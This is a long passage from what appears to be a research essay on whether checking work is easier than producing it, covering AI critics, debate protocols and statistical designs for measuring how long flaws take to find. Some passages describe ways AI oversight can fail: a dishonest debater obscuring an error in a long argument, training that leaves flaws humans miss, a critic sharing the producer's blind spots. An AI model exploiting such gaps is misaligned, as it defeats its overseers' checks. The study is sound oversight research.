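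The other side answered that human authors have an advantage because they can see how they arrived at a proposal and can trust that process instead of judging only the result. They can also explain the process to others, and humans find it harder to fake a whole line of thought than a conclusion. An AI system may think so differently from people that inventing a human-looking line of thought would be easier than following one. If so, Christiano's comparison with human authors is too optimistic. Testing this objection would require examining how particular AI systems reach their answers, since it has little to do with the number of possible documents.

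### One hose or two

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says that if he picked an object in his house at random and researched it in depth, he would usually find flaws that he would have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, companies have no incentive to fix them. One participant reported the opposite experience, that the more he learns about popular products, the more he discovers clever features he hadn't appreciated. Wentworth suspects that the engineers often know about the flaws, which would mean that the flaws are hard for customers to see but easy for experts.

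Wentworth had already tried to test one example in 2022. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, he described finding a portable air conditioner on Amazon with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 stars. It had a single hose running to the window. Such a machine cools some of the room's air and uses the rest to carry heat out through the hose, so warm outdoor air leaks into the house to replace the air that left. A second hose would avoid this by drawing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. He argued that buyers feel the cold air coming from the machine and don't blame it for the warm air leaking in elsewhere.

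Christiano agreed that one hose is less efficient than two, but he thought the difference was modest. Each unit of air that leaves through the hose removes heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. The outdoor air that replaces it brings back heat in proportion to how much hotter the outdoors is than the room. The machine therefore wastes a fraction

$$\frac{T_{\text{outside}}-T_{\text{inside}}}{T_{\text{exhaust}}-T_{\text{inside}}}$$

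of its work. If it is 90°F outside and 80°F inside, and the exhaust is 130°F, the loss is 10/50, or 20%. Christiano's overall estimate was 25–30%, which means that a second hose would increase the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors by 33–43%.

Before running the test, Wentworth (2022) predicted in *Preregistration* that the second hose would increase the temperature difference by at least 50%. His confidence in this had risen from 80% to about 90%, and his median guess was that the difference would double. He planned to attach a cardboard tube to his one-hose machine as a second hose, run it in a bedroom until the temperature stopped changing, and average readings from nine places in the room. He admitted that he had cherry-picked the example, so being right would only weakly support his general view, while being wrong would count against it more.

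Two months later, he reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* that both predictions had failed. The second hose increased the temperature difference between the room and outdoors by only 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. But he also found that the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the air conditioner off. Either the room was warming up very slowly or cooler neighbouring rooms were affecting it, so outdoor temperature was a poor baseline. Relative to the room's temperature with the machine off, two hoses cooled it about twice as much as one.

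A critic pointed out that when he measured the room with the machine off, it was evening and cooler outside than during the other tests. Adjusting for this gives a smaller benefit, as the table shows.

| Measure | One hose | Two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned measure, low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Planned measure, high fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Wentworth's reanalysis, high fan | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |
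| Critic's adjustment, low fan | 7.5°F | 9.6°F | 28% |
| Critic's adjustment, high fan | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |

Another critic said each test should have lasted more than a day, because a building takes about that long to adjust to a change in temperature. Wentworth's runs were too short to settle the size of the effect. He was right to question his planned measure once he saw how cool the room was with the machine off, but he chose the new analysis after seeing the data, and its result matched his original guess. He told readers to be suspicious of it for that reason, and admitted he was slightly concerned that he was avoiding evidence against his view.

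The larger question was whether buyers would choose a second hose if they understood the problem. Wentworth thought they obviously would, because a hose costs about $20 and the machine costs $300 to $500. Several readers disagreed. One noted that a single hose had cooled the room to about 66°F, which is already colder than many people want. An engineer pointed out that a second hose might require a bigger box, which would raise shipping costs and could push the price beyond what customers will pay. Another reader knew about the problem but bought a one-hose machine because it was cheaper and he had to move it every day. But a reader who had worked on energy-efficiency rules argued that two hoses probably give more cooling for the money, and that buyers don't realise it.

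The test therefore shows only that some buyers may have missed a serious flaw. It is even weaker evidence of how common such flaws are. Wentworth's claim was about an object picked at random, but he tested one he had picked because he already believed it was flawed. Researching twenty randomly chosen objects would have been much more informative, though much more work.

The argument gives some idea of how long it takes to judge a fairly simple machine. Christiano had spent well over an hour and a half researching air conditioners, and afterwards he found two mistakes in his estimate that had cancelled each other out. He had overestimated the temperature of the exhaust, and he had missed a consideration about how much outdoor air leaks in, which roughly halved the loss. Another reader pointed out the second mistake, which Christiano thought he would have noticed himself within a few hours.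 After correcting both mistakes and allowing for humidity, he raised his best guess to a loss of 35–40%, which corresponds to a 54–67% benefit from the second hose.

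## Finding a flaw and confirming one that has been pointed out

Christiano corrected his air conditioner estimate after another reader told him what he had left out. His case for delegating work to AI systems relies on the same thing happening on a large scale. In the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he and Wentworth agree that finding a flaw can be very hard but disagree about whether confirming one can be hard too.

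Wentworth said that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a piece of software is secure. Christiano agreed that this is true of arbitrary software, since a defender has to rule out holes everywhere. But he said that while it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, in practice it is quite easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. A defender can therefore leave the search to others, such as AI systems, and check only what they report. Christiano said that software with a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm would be a much more interesting counterexample.

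A programming mistake shows why he expects confirmation to be easy. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for code that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. A reviewer could easily approve that line, because it seems to do what the user asked. If someone tells her to try a folder called "/safedir2", she can confirm the mistake in a minute.

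### Counterexamples that nobody notices

Wentworth replied that if hard-to-confirm flaws existed, he would usually expect not to notice them. Even if someone showed him one, he would have trouble verifying that it was real. So the fact that Christiano hasn't seen any is at most very weak evidence that they are rare.

How weak it is depends on how often people recognise such a case when they meet one. Suppose someone has come across n correct reports of flaws. Let f be the share of correct reports that are hard to confirm, and d the chance that she realises, when she meets one of these, that the report is correct but hard to confirm. The probability that she has never knowingly seen an example is

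$$(1-fd)^n$$

Suppose she has seen 200 reports and started out thinking f equally likely to be 10% or zero. If d is 1%, she has an 82% chance of seeing no examples even when one report in ten is hard to confirm. Seeing none should therefore lower her probability that such reports are common only from 50% to 45%. If d is 20%, the chance of seeing none is under 2%, so her experience nearly settles whether such reports are common.

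Christiano's answer gives several ways to raise d. Besides sorting flaws by the hours they take, he suggests looking at fields where the truth eventually comes out. If Alice says that a program has a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can attack the program. If the attack works, everyone learns that her report was correct, though they couldn't confirm it by reading it. He also suggests asking people to construct hard examples, since delegation depends on whether a slightly superhuman AI could find one, not on whether one exists.

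This answer works well for software but less well for claims that nobody can demonstrate, such as that a plan will fail in thirty years. Demonstrations can be difficult even in software. One programmer in the discussion said he had sometimes known exactly what a bug was and still couldn't write an automated test to verify the fix.

Wentworth also cited jury trials as indirect evidence, calling them notoriously unreliable. He inferred that a lawyer can sometimes point out a real problem in the other side's case that a typical juror can't verify. He thought it was a big leap to assume that cleverer people don't have the same trouble with harder arguments.

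Another participant objected that juries could be unreliable for other reasons. The court may explain badly what jurors have to decide, or jurors may understand the criteria and ignore them. Wentworth's inference depends on a third explanation, that jurors sincerely try to apply the criteria and fail, which the participant guessed was the least important. It also requires that jurors misjudge the arguments they heard. If a jury reaches a false verdict because a lawyer never mentioned the decisive fact, that doesn't show that jurors fail to confirm flaws pointed out to them. The general record of juries is mixed, and the law professor Somin reviews evidence for and against their knowledge and objectivity. It would be more informative to show mock jurors a case with a known error, have one lawyer point it out, and count how many accept the correction.

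### After the last reported flaw

Even if every correct report of a flaw is easy to confirm, the owner of a program may not know whether it is safe to use. The participant who doubted the value of repairing flaws one by one added that repairs can conflict. For example, a test for a disease can avoid all false alarms by calling everyone healthy, or catch every case by calling everyone ill. Fixing both faults at once is hard, so a critic who mentions only one at a time could keep the test's designer going back and forth forever.

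*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) provides some evidence about how many errors remain after a round of corrections. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because they missed partly different errors. An editor who fixed everything the systems reported would still leave seven of the planted errors, which none of them had found.

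All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An omission is harder to notice than a wrong number on the page because the critic must already know what should have been there. Litvak's errors may not resemble those in real papers. He also didn't count false reports, so we don't know how many wrong claims the editor would have had to reject to get her 93 correct ones.

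One participant in the forum discussion thought the dispute combines two separate claims. The first is that making something work for every input is harder than making it work for one. The second is that finding a noteworthy example is harder than verifying that it is noteworthy. He thought both were probably true, and Litvak's result fits this. Critics can make finding flaws take much less effort, but they don't show when to stop looking. Statisticians can, however, estimate how many flaws remain from how much the findings of independent critics overlap.

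### How readers use criticism

A critic that finds many flaws is valuable even if it also makes mistakes, as long as people usually accept correct criticisms and reject false ones. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a post by a former colleague of OpenAI's alignment researchers, calls this kind of help a critical step in the most realistic current plans for aligning powerful AI.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested model-written critiques on short summaries of stories and articles. In one example, a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the model criticized it for not mentioning that the setting is a video game. The story ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", so a reader who had missed the clue could confirm the criticism by looking at the last line. Readers found about 50% more flaws when they had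 the model's critiques. People had made some of the summaries misleading on purpose, and assisted readers found the intended flaw in these 50% more often.

For every ten flaws that unassisted readers found, assisted readers reported about fifteen, roughly ten taken directly from the model and five their own. Assisted readers may have found fewer flaws themselves because they searched less hard when they had help, or because the model had already listed flaws they would have found anyway. The difference matters if the model tends to miss one important kind of flaw, because readers who search less hard will miss it too.

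Two years later, McAleese and colleagues paid programmers with a median of five years' Python experience to review ChatGPT's coding answers, some of which contained planted bugs. A typical review took about 50 minutes. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise code, caught many more of the planted bugs than the programmers did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the programmers writing shorter reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

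When the programmers started from CriticGPT's critique, they wrote more thorough reviews than when they worked alone. They often deleted the model's comments, but their reviews still contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than those of programmers working alone, though fewer than CriticGPT's own. The programmers had relevant experience and the pieces of code were short, yet they kept some criticisms they should have deleted.

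CriticGPT was also tested on answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, a second person read its critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. In a separate sample without critiques, the second person gave a similarly bad rating only 6% of the time. If each answer takes ten minutes to assess, a reader needs on average about 42 minutes to find a bad answer with the critic and 2 hours 47 minutes without it. In general, if a reader spends t minutes on each report and a share r of the reports is correct, she spends an average of t/r minutes for every real flaw.

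The 24% covers only answers that the model had picked out as suspicious, so much of the fourfold gain may come from directing readers to worse answers rather than from making them better at seeing flaws. Some readers may also have believed false criticisms.

Models have improved a lot since then, but false criticism is still a problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, against 48.2% for the top-rated human review. But GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct, so a reader would still have to check each one.

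The scientists' comments suggest that some of these checks are much easier than others. One paper described a device as having no protective coating and also as coated with parylene, a kind of plastic. Only an AI reviewer had asked about this contradiction, which anyone can confirm by comparing two sentences. In another case, an AI reviewer seems to have complained that a method didn't beat an existing level of accuracy. A scientist replied that the goal may have been to get closer to that accuracy, not to exceed it. A reader from outside the field might well have accepted the complaint.

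*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where respondents had similar experiences. They valued the reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed, but complained that the reviews misread papers, created extra work by being too long, and could mislead the people making decisions.

If everyone reads the same critique, their judgements may also become less independent. In an experiment in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With so few ratings, the difference could be chance, but the experiment is worth repeating with more papers because additional reviewers add little if they all rely on the same critique.

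Most experiments record only whether a reader accepts or rejects a solution, which can hide mistakes in confirming a flaw. If a reader rejects a flawed proof because she believes a false criticism of a correct step, the experiment still counts her as correct. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, with notes from experts on where the errors are. With these notes, researchers can check whether a reader rejected a solution for the right reason.

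### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Christiano doesn't think a flaw gets much harder to confirm when the producer has hidden it on purpose. He expects that if a trick fooled him, someone could point it out and he would then see it. The evidence that deliberate flaws are harder to find is better than the evidence about whether they are harder to confirm.

McAleese and colleagues compared planted bugs with natural ones and found that the planted bugs were harder for people to catch. The programmers who planted them had access to an AI critic and were asked to keep bugs that it missed at least once in three tries, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because a reviewer had already caught every natural bug in the sample.

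Honest mistakes can also be concentrated where reviewers don't look. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this will happen when developers train AI systems on human approval. Training discourages only the mistakes that people notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that people miss.

Suppose a system writes 100 flawed reports, 50 with obvious flaws that a reviewer catches 90% of the time and 50 with subtle flaws that she catches 10% of the time. She catches 50 in total. Now suppose training removes each kind of flaw in proportion to how often she catches it. That leaves 5 obvious flaws and 45 subtle ones, and she catches only 9 of these 50, or 18%.

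The system has improved, since 41 flawed reports now get past her instead of 50. But she finds 9, and if she still believes she catches half of all flaws, she will conclude she missed about 9 more, when she missed 41. To avoid this error, she would have to measure her detection rate again after every round of training.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no human colleague would. A system might write a test of whether another model is secretly scheming and save it as "scheming_test.py", a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. A reviewer would probably see the problem immediately if someone mentioned the file name, but she may never think to check it. Christiano's proposal handles this kind of flaw best, as long as the critic doesn't overlook it too. Bowkis and colleagues warn that it might, because AI systems often have similar training and the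 critic is sometimes a copy of the producer.

### A false step that neither side can locate

In the cases so far, a critic who knows about a flaw can say where it is. In 2020 Beth Barnes and colleagues described an exception in their study of debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and point out flaws in each other's arguments to help a judge decide. They found that a dishonest debater could give an argument with so many steps that both debaters knew it probably contained an error but neither could find it. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

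The earlier product of two primes, 1,022,117, also shows how someone can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose a debater claims that the number is prime. She only has to rule out divisors from 2 to 1,010, because a number that isn't prime always has a prime divisor no larger than its square root. She splits the range into 101 blocks of at most ten numbers and claims, for each block, that it contains no divisor. Her opponent uses the fact that for any odd prime p, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. For 1,022,117 the remainder is different, so the opponent knows that the number isn't prime and that one of the 101 claims must be false, but can't tell from this calculation which one.

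With a number this small, she could check every block. If the primes were as long as Cook's, a computer could still quickly show that their product isn't prime, but nobody could find the false claim. She can at least show the judge her calculation here, but in other cases she may have no evidence that the judge would understand. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts the next word of a document from many small patterns that it couldn't list. Saunders and colleagues found a related gap in their models, which seemed to detect some flaws that they didn't describe in their critiques. The gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models.

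Now suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument with 100 steps, exactly one of them false, and the judge has time to check only one. An opponent who has to guess which step to challenge will expose the error 1% of the time. The judge can't reject every argument that an opponent calls wrong, because an opponent could say the same about a sound argument of the same length. Questioning the dishonest debater doesn't help either, since she doesn't know where the error is. Nobody can report which step is false, even if Christiano is right that correct reports are easy to confirm.

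In theoretical work from 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate meant to protect the honest side. It applies to questions that someone could answer by following a known procedure of manageable length. The honest debater can carry out the procedure herself and point to a step where her opponent departs from it. She needs no more computing power than the procedure requires, even if her opponent has vastly more.

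Many important questions have no such procedure. The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate for these questions in 2025. One system, the prover, divides its main claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability without having to identify which is false. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and argues that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

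This shifts the disadvantage of not knowing where the error is onto the dishonest prover. If the estimator gives each of the 100 steps a 99% probability of being true, and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are true is only about 37%, as it was for Wentworth's product with 100 parts, so she has failed to establish her conclusion. To establish it, she would have to show that particular steps deserve a higher probability, and she doesn't know which ones do.

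But an honest prover with 100 true steps might get the same estimates, so the guarantee only covers stable arguments, where small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. An argument that needs all 100 steps isn't stable, because raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% raises the conclusion's probability from 37% to 90%. An argument based on ten independent pieces of evidence, any six of which would be enough, is much more stable. If each piece has a 90% chance of being right, the conclusion has a probability of 99.8%, and if each has only an 80% chance, it is still 97%. An honest prover can therefore win if she can find a stable argument, but nobody knows how many important questions have one.

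Even a stable argument can fail if its evidence isn't independent. Bowkis, Irving and colleagues say that debate doesn't yet have a good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. If ten pieces of evidence all rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the conclusion's probability is at most about 90%, not the 99.8% it would be if their errors were independent.

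## How the test would be run

Christiano proposed looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to notice, but he didn't describe a procedure. Trading examples wouldn't be enough. Wentworth could produce a bug that took a month to find, Christiano could answer with a hundred that took ten minutes each, and neither would learn how common the two kinds are. To find out, researchers would have to:

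1. Choose a body of work, such as all the changes that programmers made to a large program in one year, and draw solutions from it at random.
2. Obtain flawed solutions, either by planting errors or by using errors that came to light after people had accepted the work, and mix them with sound ones.
3. Assign the solutions at random to readers with different levels of knowledge, without telling them which are flawed.
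4. Record the hours until each reader correctly describes the flaw, or until she stops looking.
5. Record every false alarm.
6. Show the known flaws to new readers and record how long they take to confirm them.
7. Record how long each solution took to produce.

The choice of a body of work determines what the results apply to. Wentworth tested an air conditioner because he already thought it was flawed, so his example isn't representative. A collection of famous mistakes wouldn't be representative either, since mistakes often become famous because they were unusually hard to find.

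The researchers also have to decide in advance how bad a defect must be to count as a flaw. Recchia and colleagues concentrated on errors serious enough to make the final answer wrong. This rule is clear for a medical question or a calculation, but it doesn't work for a business plan, which has no final answer.

### Collecting flaws by how long they take

There is a precedent for requesting flaws according to how long they take to solve. In *Send us example gnarly bugs*, Barnes, Kinniment and Lin (2023) asked programmers for code with a bug that would take a competent engineer at least six hours to solve, and ideally more than twenty. The request was for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which wanted 10 to 30 examples to try on AI models and offered at least $200 for each.

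A collection like this can't show how common such bugs are, because METR asked only for long ones. A test would need a random sample to estimate how common each kind of flaw is. It would also need a targeted search for flaws that take a hundred hours, because a random sample might contain too few to study.

METR's hours also measure something different from the time to find. A programmer hunting one of these bugs usually knows that it exists, because the program crashes or gives a wrong answer, while someone reading a flawed proof gets no such warning. METR also counts the programmer's time until she has solved the problem, rather than until she has understood it. One programmer who answered the call, Michael Roe, described a line of code that checked for one version of a processor when it should have checked for any 64-bit version. Finding that line took days of tracing through thousands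 of others, but the mistake was obvious once he saw it and would take perhaps a minute to confirm.

Barnes explained in the comments that METR wanted bugs that somebody had already solved, so that it could estimate their difficulty. Anyone who collects natural flaws faces the same restriction, because they can only collect flaws that somebody has discovered. Suppose 100 flawed papers appear in one year and readers discover 40 of the flaws within five years, 20 of them in the first two. A researcher who then collects the known flaws will conclude that a typical flaw takes two years to discover, although the typical time for all 100 papers is more than five years.

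The number of years before someone found a flaw is also a poor measure of how many hours of reading it took, since the paper may have gone unread for most of that time. To measure reading time, the researchers would have to give the original version to new readers who haven't heard about the flaw, and keep them from looking up the correction.

Planting errors avoids these problems. The researchers know where each flaw is, even if no reader finds it, and they can choose how many of each kind to plant. But the results depend on how well the planted flaws imitate real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were harder to catch than natural ones, partly because of how they had selected both. Carelessly planted errors could just as well be too easy to catch. For some datasets, Recchia and colleagues selected existing flawed solutions, and for others they had models insert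 flaws, which experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote.

A careful test would include both planted and natural flaws in every field and compare how quickly readers catch them. If the two kinds take about equally long to catch, planted flaws are probably a reasonable substitute for natural ones. If they don't, the researchers should report the two separately and remember that their natural flaws include only those somebody found.

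### Who reads, and when the clock stops

Barnes and colleagues defined their typical solver as someone who earns $100 to $200 an hour and knows the programming language and the main tools, but who didn't write the code and isn't an expert in the part that fails. One commenter doubted that this was precise enough, because in his experience many bugs are trivial to diagnose for someone who has seen that type before and almost impossible for someone who hasn't. Barnes agreed that it would be a problem if difficulty varied wildly between people with the same qualifications on paper, and asked for better ideas.

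Familiarity with the work can matter as much as general skill. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR compared outside contractors with the people who maintained one of its own programs. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. If detection times differ by a similar factor, a flaw that an insider finds in one hour could take a competent outsider 5 to 18 hours.

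The same flaw can belong in the one-hour group for one reader and the ten-hour group for another, so the researchers should test each flaw on several laypeople, several people who work in the field, and several specialists in the exact topic, and report the results separately. They could then call a flaw "expert-only" if specialists recognise it but most other readers can't confirm it within the time limit, even after someone has explained it.

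METR set practical rules for timing in an earlier call for test tasks. The person doing a trial run must not have written the task or have special knowledge of its solution. She logs her progress about every half hour, stops the timer during breaks and while writing notes, and may spread the work over several days. METR's researchers later watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. To keep this from distorting the shortest times, the clock should start after the reader has understood the instructions but before she opens the solution.

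The clock should stop only when the reader correctly describes what is wrong, because she could reject a flawed solution for a bad reason. A marker who knows the flaw would judge her description without knowing which group she belongs to. The marker should be a specialist, because when METR had people score the fixes, the maintainers' scores correlated with one another at 88–91%, while the contractors' scores correlated at only 50–60%. If a reader reports a real flaw that the researchers didn't know about, the researchers should add it to the list and reconsider whether that solution belongs among the sound ones.

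The test must include sound solutions because otherwise a reader could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Requiring readers to describe the flaw makes this harder, but a reader could still list fifty suspicious passages and include the right one by luck. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 solutions are flawed, and that readers with ten hours catch 240 of these but also reject 140 of the 700 sound ones. Then only 63% of the solutions they reject are flawed. If the test had no sound solutions, the researchers would see an 80% success rate but wouldn't learn that readers also reject a fifth of sound solutions.

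When the test measures how long readers take to confirm a flaw, some of the flaws the researchers point out should be plausible but false. Otherwise, a reader could score perfectly by agreeing with everything. The clock should stop when the reader has given both a verdict and a reason.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Suppose the researchers give 100 flawed solutions to comparable readers, one solution each, with a limit of 100 hours. The readers catch 50 of the flaws within one hour, 80 within ten hours and 92 within a hundred. A detection curve plots the share of flaws caught against time.

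Let p be the share of all solutions that are flawed, and U(t) the share of flawed solutions that a reader hasn't caught after t hours. If there are no false alarms, every sound solution survives the search, along with a share U(t) of the flawed ones. The probability that a solution is flawed after t hours of fruitless searching is therefore

$$\frac{p\,U(t)}{p\,U(t)+(1-p)}$$

The table shows what happens to 1,000 solutions if 30% of them are flawed.

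| Hours of searching | Flawed solutions not caught | All solutions still standing | Chance that one of them is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 1 | 150 | 850 | 18% |
| 10 | 60 | 760 | 8% |
| 100 | 24 | 724 | 3% |

Later hours of searching catch far fewer flaws than the first. Searching the 850 remaining solutions for nine more hours each takes up to 7,650 hours and catches 90 flaws, or at most 85 hours per flaw. Searching the next 760 for another ninety hours each takes up to 68,400 hours and catches 36 flaws, or at most 1,900 hours per flaw, which is worthwhile for a bridge but not for a restaurant menu.

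If readers also wrongly reject a fraction a of the sound solutions, the term 1 − p in the formula becomes (1 − p)(1 − a). If a is 20%, the chance that a solution is flawed after ten hours of checking without finding a flaw rises from 7.9% to 9.7%, because fewer sound solutions remain.

The formula can also be turned round to find the time to accept. If someone is willing to accept a solution once the chance of a flaw is at most r, she has to search until

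$$U(t)\le\frac{r\,(1-p)}{(1-r)\,p}$$

For a 5% risk, the share not caught has to fall to about 12%, which happens between 10 and 100 hours. For a 1% risk, it has to fall to 2.4%. The readers never reached that share, so this test shows only that the time to accept at a 1% risk is more than 100 hours.

The median time to find a flaw, which is one hour, doesn't show how likely it is that a flaw remains after a long search. Suppose that in a second field readers catch half the flaws in the first hour and the rest in the next, and that in a third they catch half in the first hour and never find another. All three fields have the same median, but after ten hours without finding anything, the chance of a flaw is 8% in the original field, zero in the second and 18% in the third. Christiano and Wentworth could therefore agree about the median and still disagree about whether it is safe to delegate.

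Fitting a smooth curve to the easier cases doesn't solve this problem. METR found that the time people take to complete a task is roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Suppose the researchers stopped their test after ten hours and fitted a log-normal curve to the results. With 50% caught in one hour and 80% in ten, the curve predicts that about 95% will be caught in a hundred. That leaves 5% uncaught, when readers really missed 8%, and it would put the chance of a flaw after a hundred hours at 2% instead of 3%.

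A hundred flawed solutions is also a small sample for estimating rare events. If readers miss 8 out of 100, the true share could be from 4% to 15%. The chance that a solution is flawed after a hundred hours of checking have found no flaw could then be from about 2% to 6%.

### Readers who give up

The eight readers who found nothing in 100 hours are censored observations. If the researchers dropped these cases because they have no finishing time, they would conclude that readers catch every flaw within 100 hours. The formula would then put the chance that a solution is flawed after a fruitless 100-hour search at zero, when it is really 3%.

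Researchers often drop such cases when they measure how long tasks take. For one set of tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR kept the times of 286 successful attempts out of about 460. The excluded attempts included failures, attempts on tasks METR wasn't using, and attempts in which people had broken the rules. *Think Fast* (2026), which also measures difficulty by how long people take, used 495 correct attempts out of 733 for its timings.

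METR kept only the successful attempts because it wanted to compare people with AI models, and some people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom. But its researchers warn that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the longest ones, which often fewer than half of the people completed. The bias would matter more in a test of checking, because the dispute is about the long cases.

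The analysis needs to treat readers who leave early differently from readers who reach the time limit. Suppose 100 readers each have a flawed solution and 50 of them find the flaw in the first hour. Of the other 50, 20 then leave and 30 continue, and 18 of those 30 find the flaw within ten hours. The success rate would be 85% (68 out of 80) if the 20 who left were ignored, and 68% if they were counted as failures.

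The usual solution, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial, is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It uses each reader for as long as she was searching. If nᵢ readers are still searching at the start of period i and dᵢ of them find the flaw during it, the share of flaws not caught by the end is

$$\prod_i\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)=\left(1-\frac{50}{100}\right)\left(1-\frac{18}{30}\right)=20\%$$

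The estimated success rate is therefore 80%, assuming the people who left would have done as well as those who stayed. The true rate could be as low as 68% if those who left were all hopelessly stuck, or as high as 88% if they were all about to succeed.

People often leave because they are stuck. METR's researchers say that their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Paying readers by the hour would remove that temptation, though it would give them less reason to hurry. Asking each reader why she stopped would also help, since stopping because of illness is not evidence about the flaw.

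The researchers could also assign time limits at random. A random limit doesn't depend on how hard a flaw is to find, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate would remain valid. Shorter limits would also save a lot of money. With a 100-hour limit for everyone, the detection curve above implies that readers would spend at most 2,350 hours on 100 flawed solutions, plus another 10,000 hours on 100 sound ones if they used all their time. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $1.2 million with only one reader per solution. But if most readers stop early, few will search long enough to find the hardest flaws.

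### Flaws that nobody found

To plot the detection curve, the researchers must know which solutions are flawed. They know which ones they planted flaws in, but the supposedly sound solutions may contain natural flaws that everyone has missed.

They can estimate how many from the overlap between independent readers. Suppose that two readers check the same long report. One finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, of which 6 are the same, so they have found 16 different flaws. The second reader found 6 of the first reader's 12, or half. If she also found half of all the flaws in the report, her 10 must be half of the total:

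$$\frac{12\times10}{6}=20$$

Four flaws are therefore probably still hidden. This calculation is called the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. Biologists use it to estimate how many animals there are by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on working with AI tools, credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections. The readers have to keep separate lists because the method needs the number of flaws found only by the first reader, only by the second, and by both (*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, 2017).

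The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. If the readers had found five flaws in common instead of six, it would be 24 flaws in total, with 7 still hidden. If they had found seven in common, it would be about 17 in total, with 2 hidden. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors.

A more serious problem is that readers tend to miss the same flaws, and adding readers doesn't fix this. Suppose a report has 10 obvious flaws, which each reader catches 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each reader catches 10% of the time. On average, each of two readers finds 11 flaws, 8.3 of which the other also finds. Together they find 13.7 different flaws, so about 16 remain. But the formula gives a total of 14.6, which would leave only about one.

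Both readers find most of the obvious flaws, so their lists overlap a lot, which makes it look as if they have found nearly everything. Flaws that neither reader could notice don't affect the calculation. Litvak's AI reviewers had a blind spot of this kind, since the seven planted errors that all of them missed were omissions.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reader checks only the statistics and the other checks only the references, they will find few flaws in common, even if together they find every flaw. To avoid this, both should read the whole report with the same instructions.

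Statisticians have more elaborate versions of the method, which *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts into four types according to whether they treat all flaws as equally easy to find and all readers as equally able. The two-reader formula lets readers differ in ability but assumes that each reader is equally likely to find any of the flaws. A version that lets some flaws be harder to find than others would give a better estimate for the report with 20 subtle flaws, if enough readers check it. None of these methods can count flaws that no reader has any chance of finding, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

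The same calculation works for whole solutions. Two teams could independently check the same 500 solutions, and the overlap between their lists of flawed ones could be used to estimate how many both teams had missed. The share of flawed solutions affects every figure in the table above. If the true share is 40% instead of 30%, the chance that a solution is flawed after a hundred hours of checking have found no flaw rises from 3% to 5%.

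### Separating the cost of refuting from the cost of solving

To tell whether checking is easier than producing, the researchers need to know how long each solution took to produce as well as how long its flaw took to find. Ten hours of checking is very little for a proof that took 2,000 hours to write, but a lot for a contract that took five. Production time includes failed attempts. If a mathematician spends 500 hours on each of four attempts and only the last one works, that proof took her 2,000 hours.

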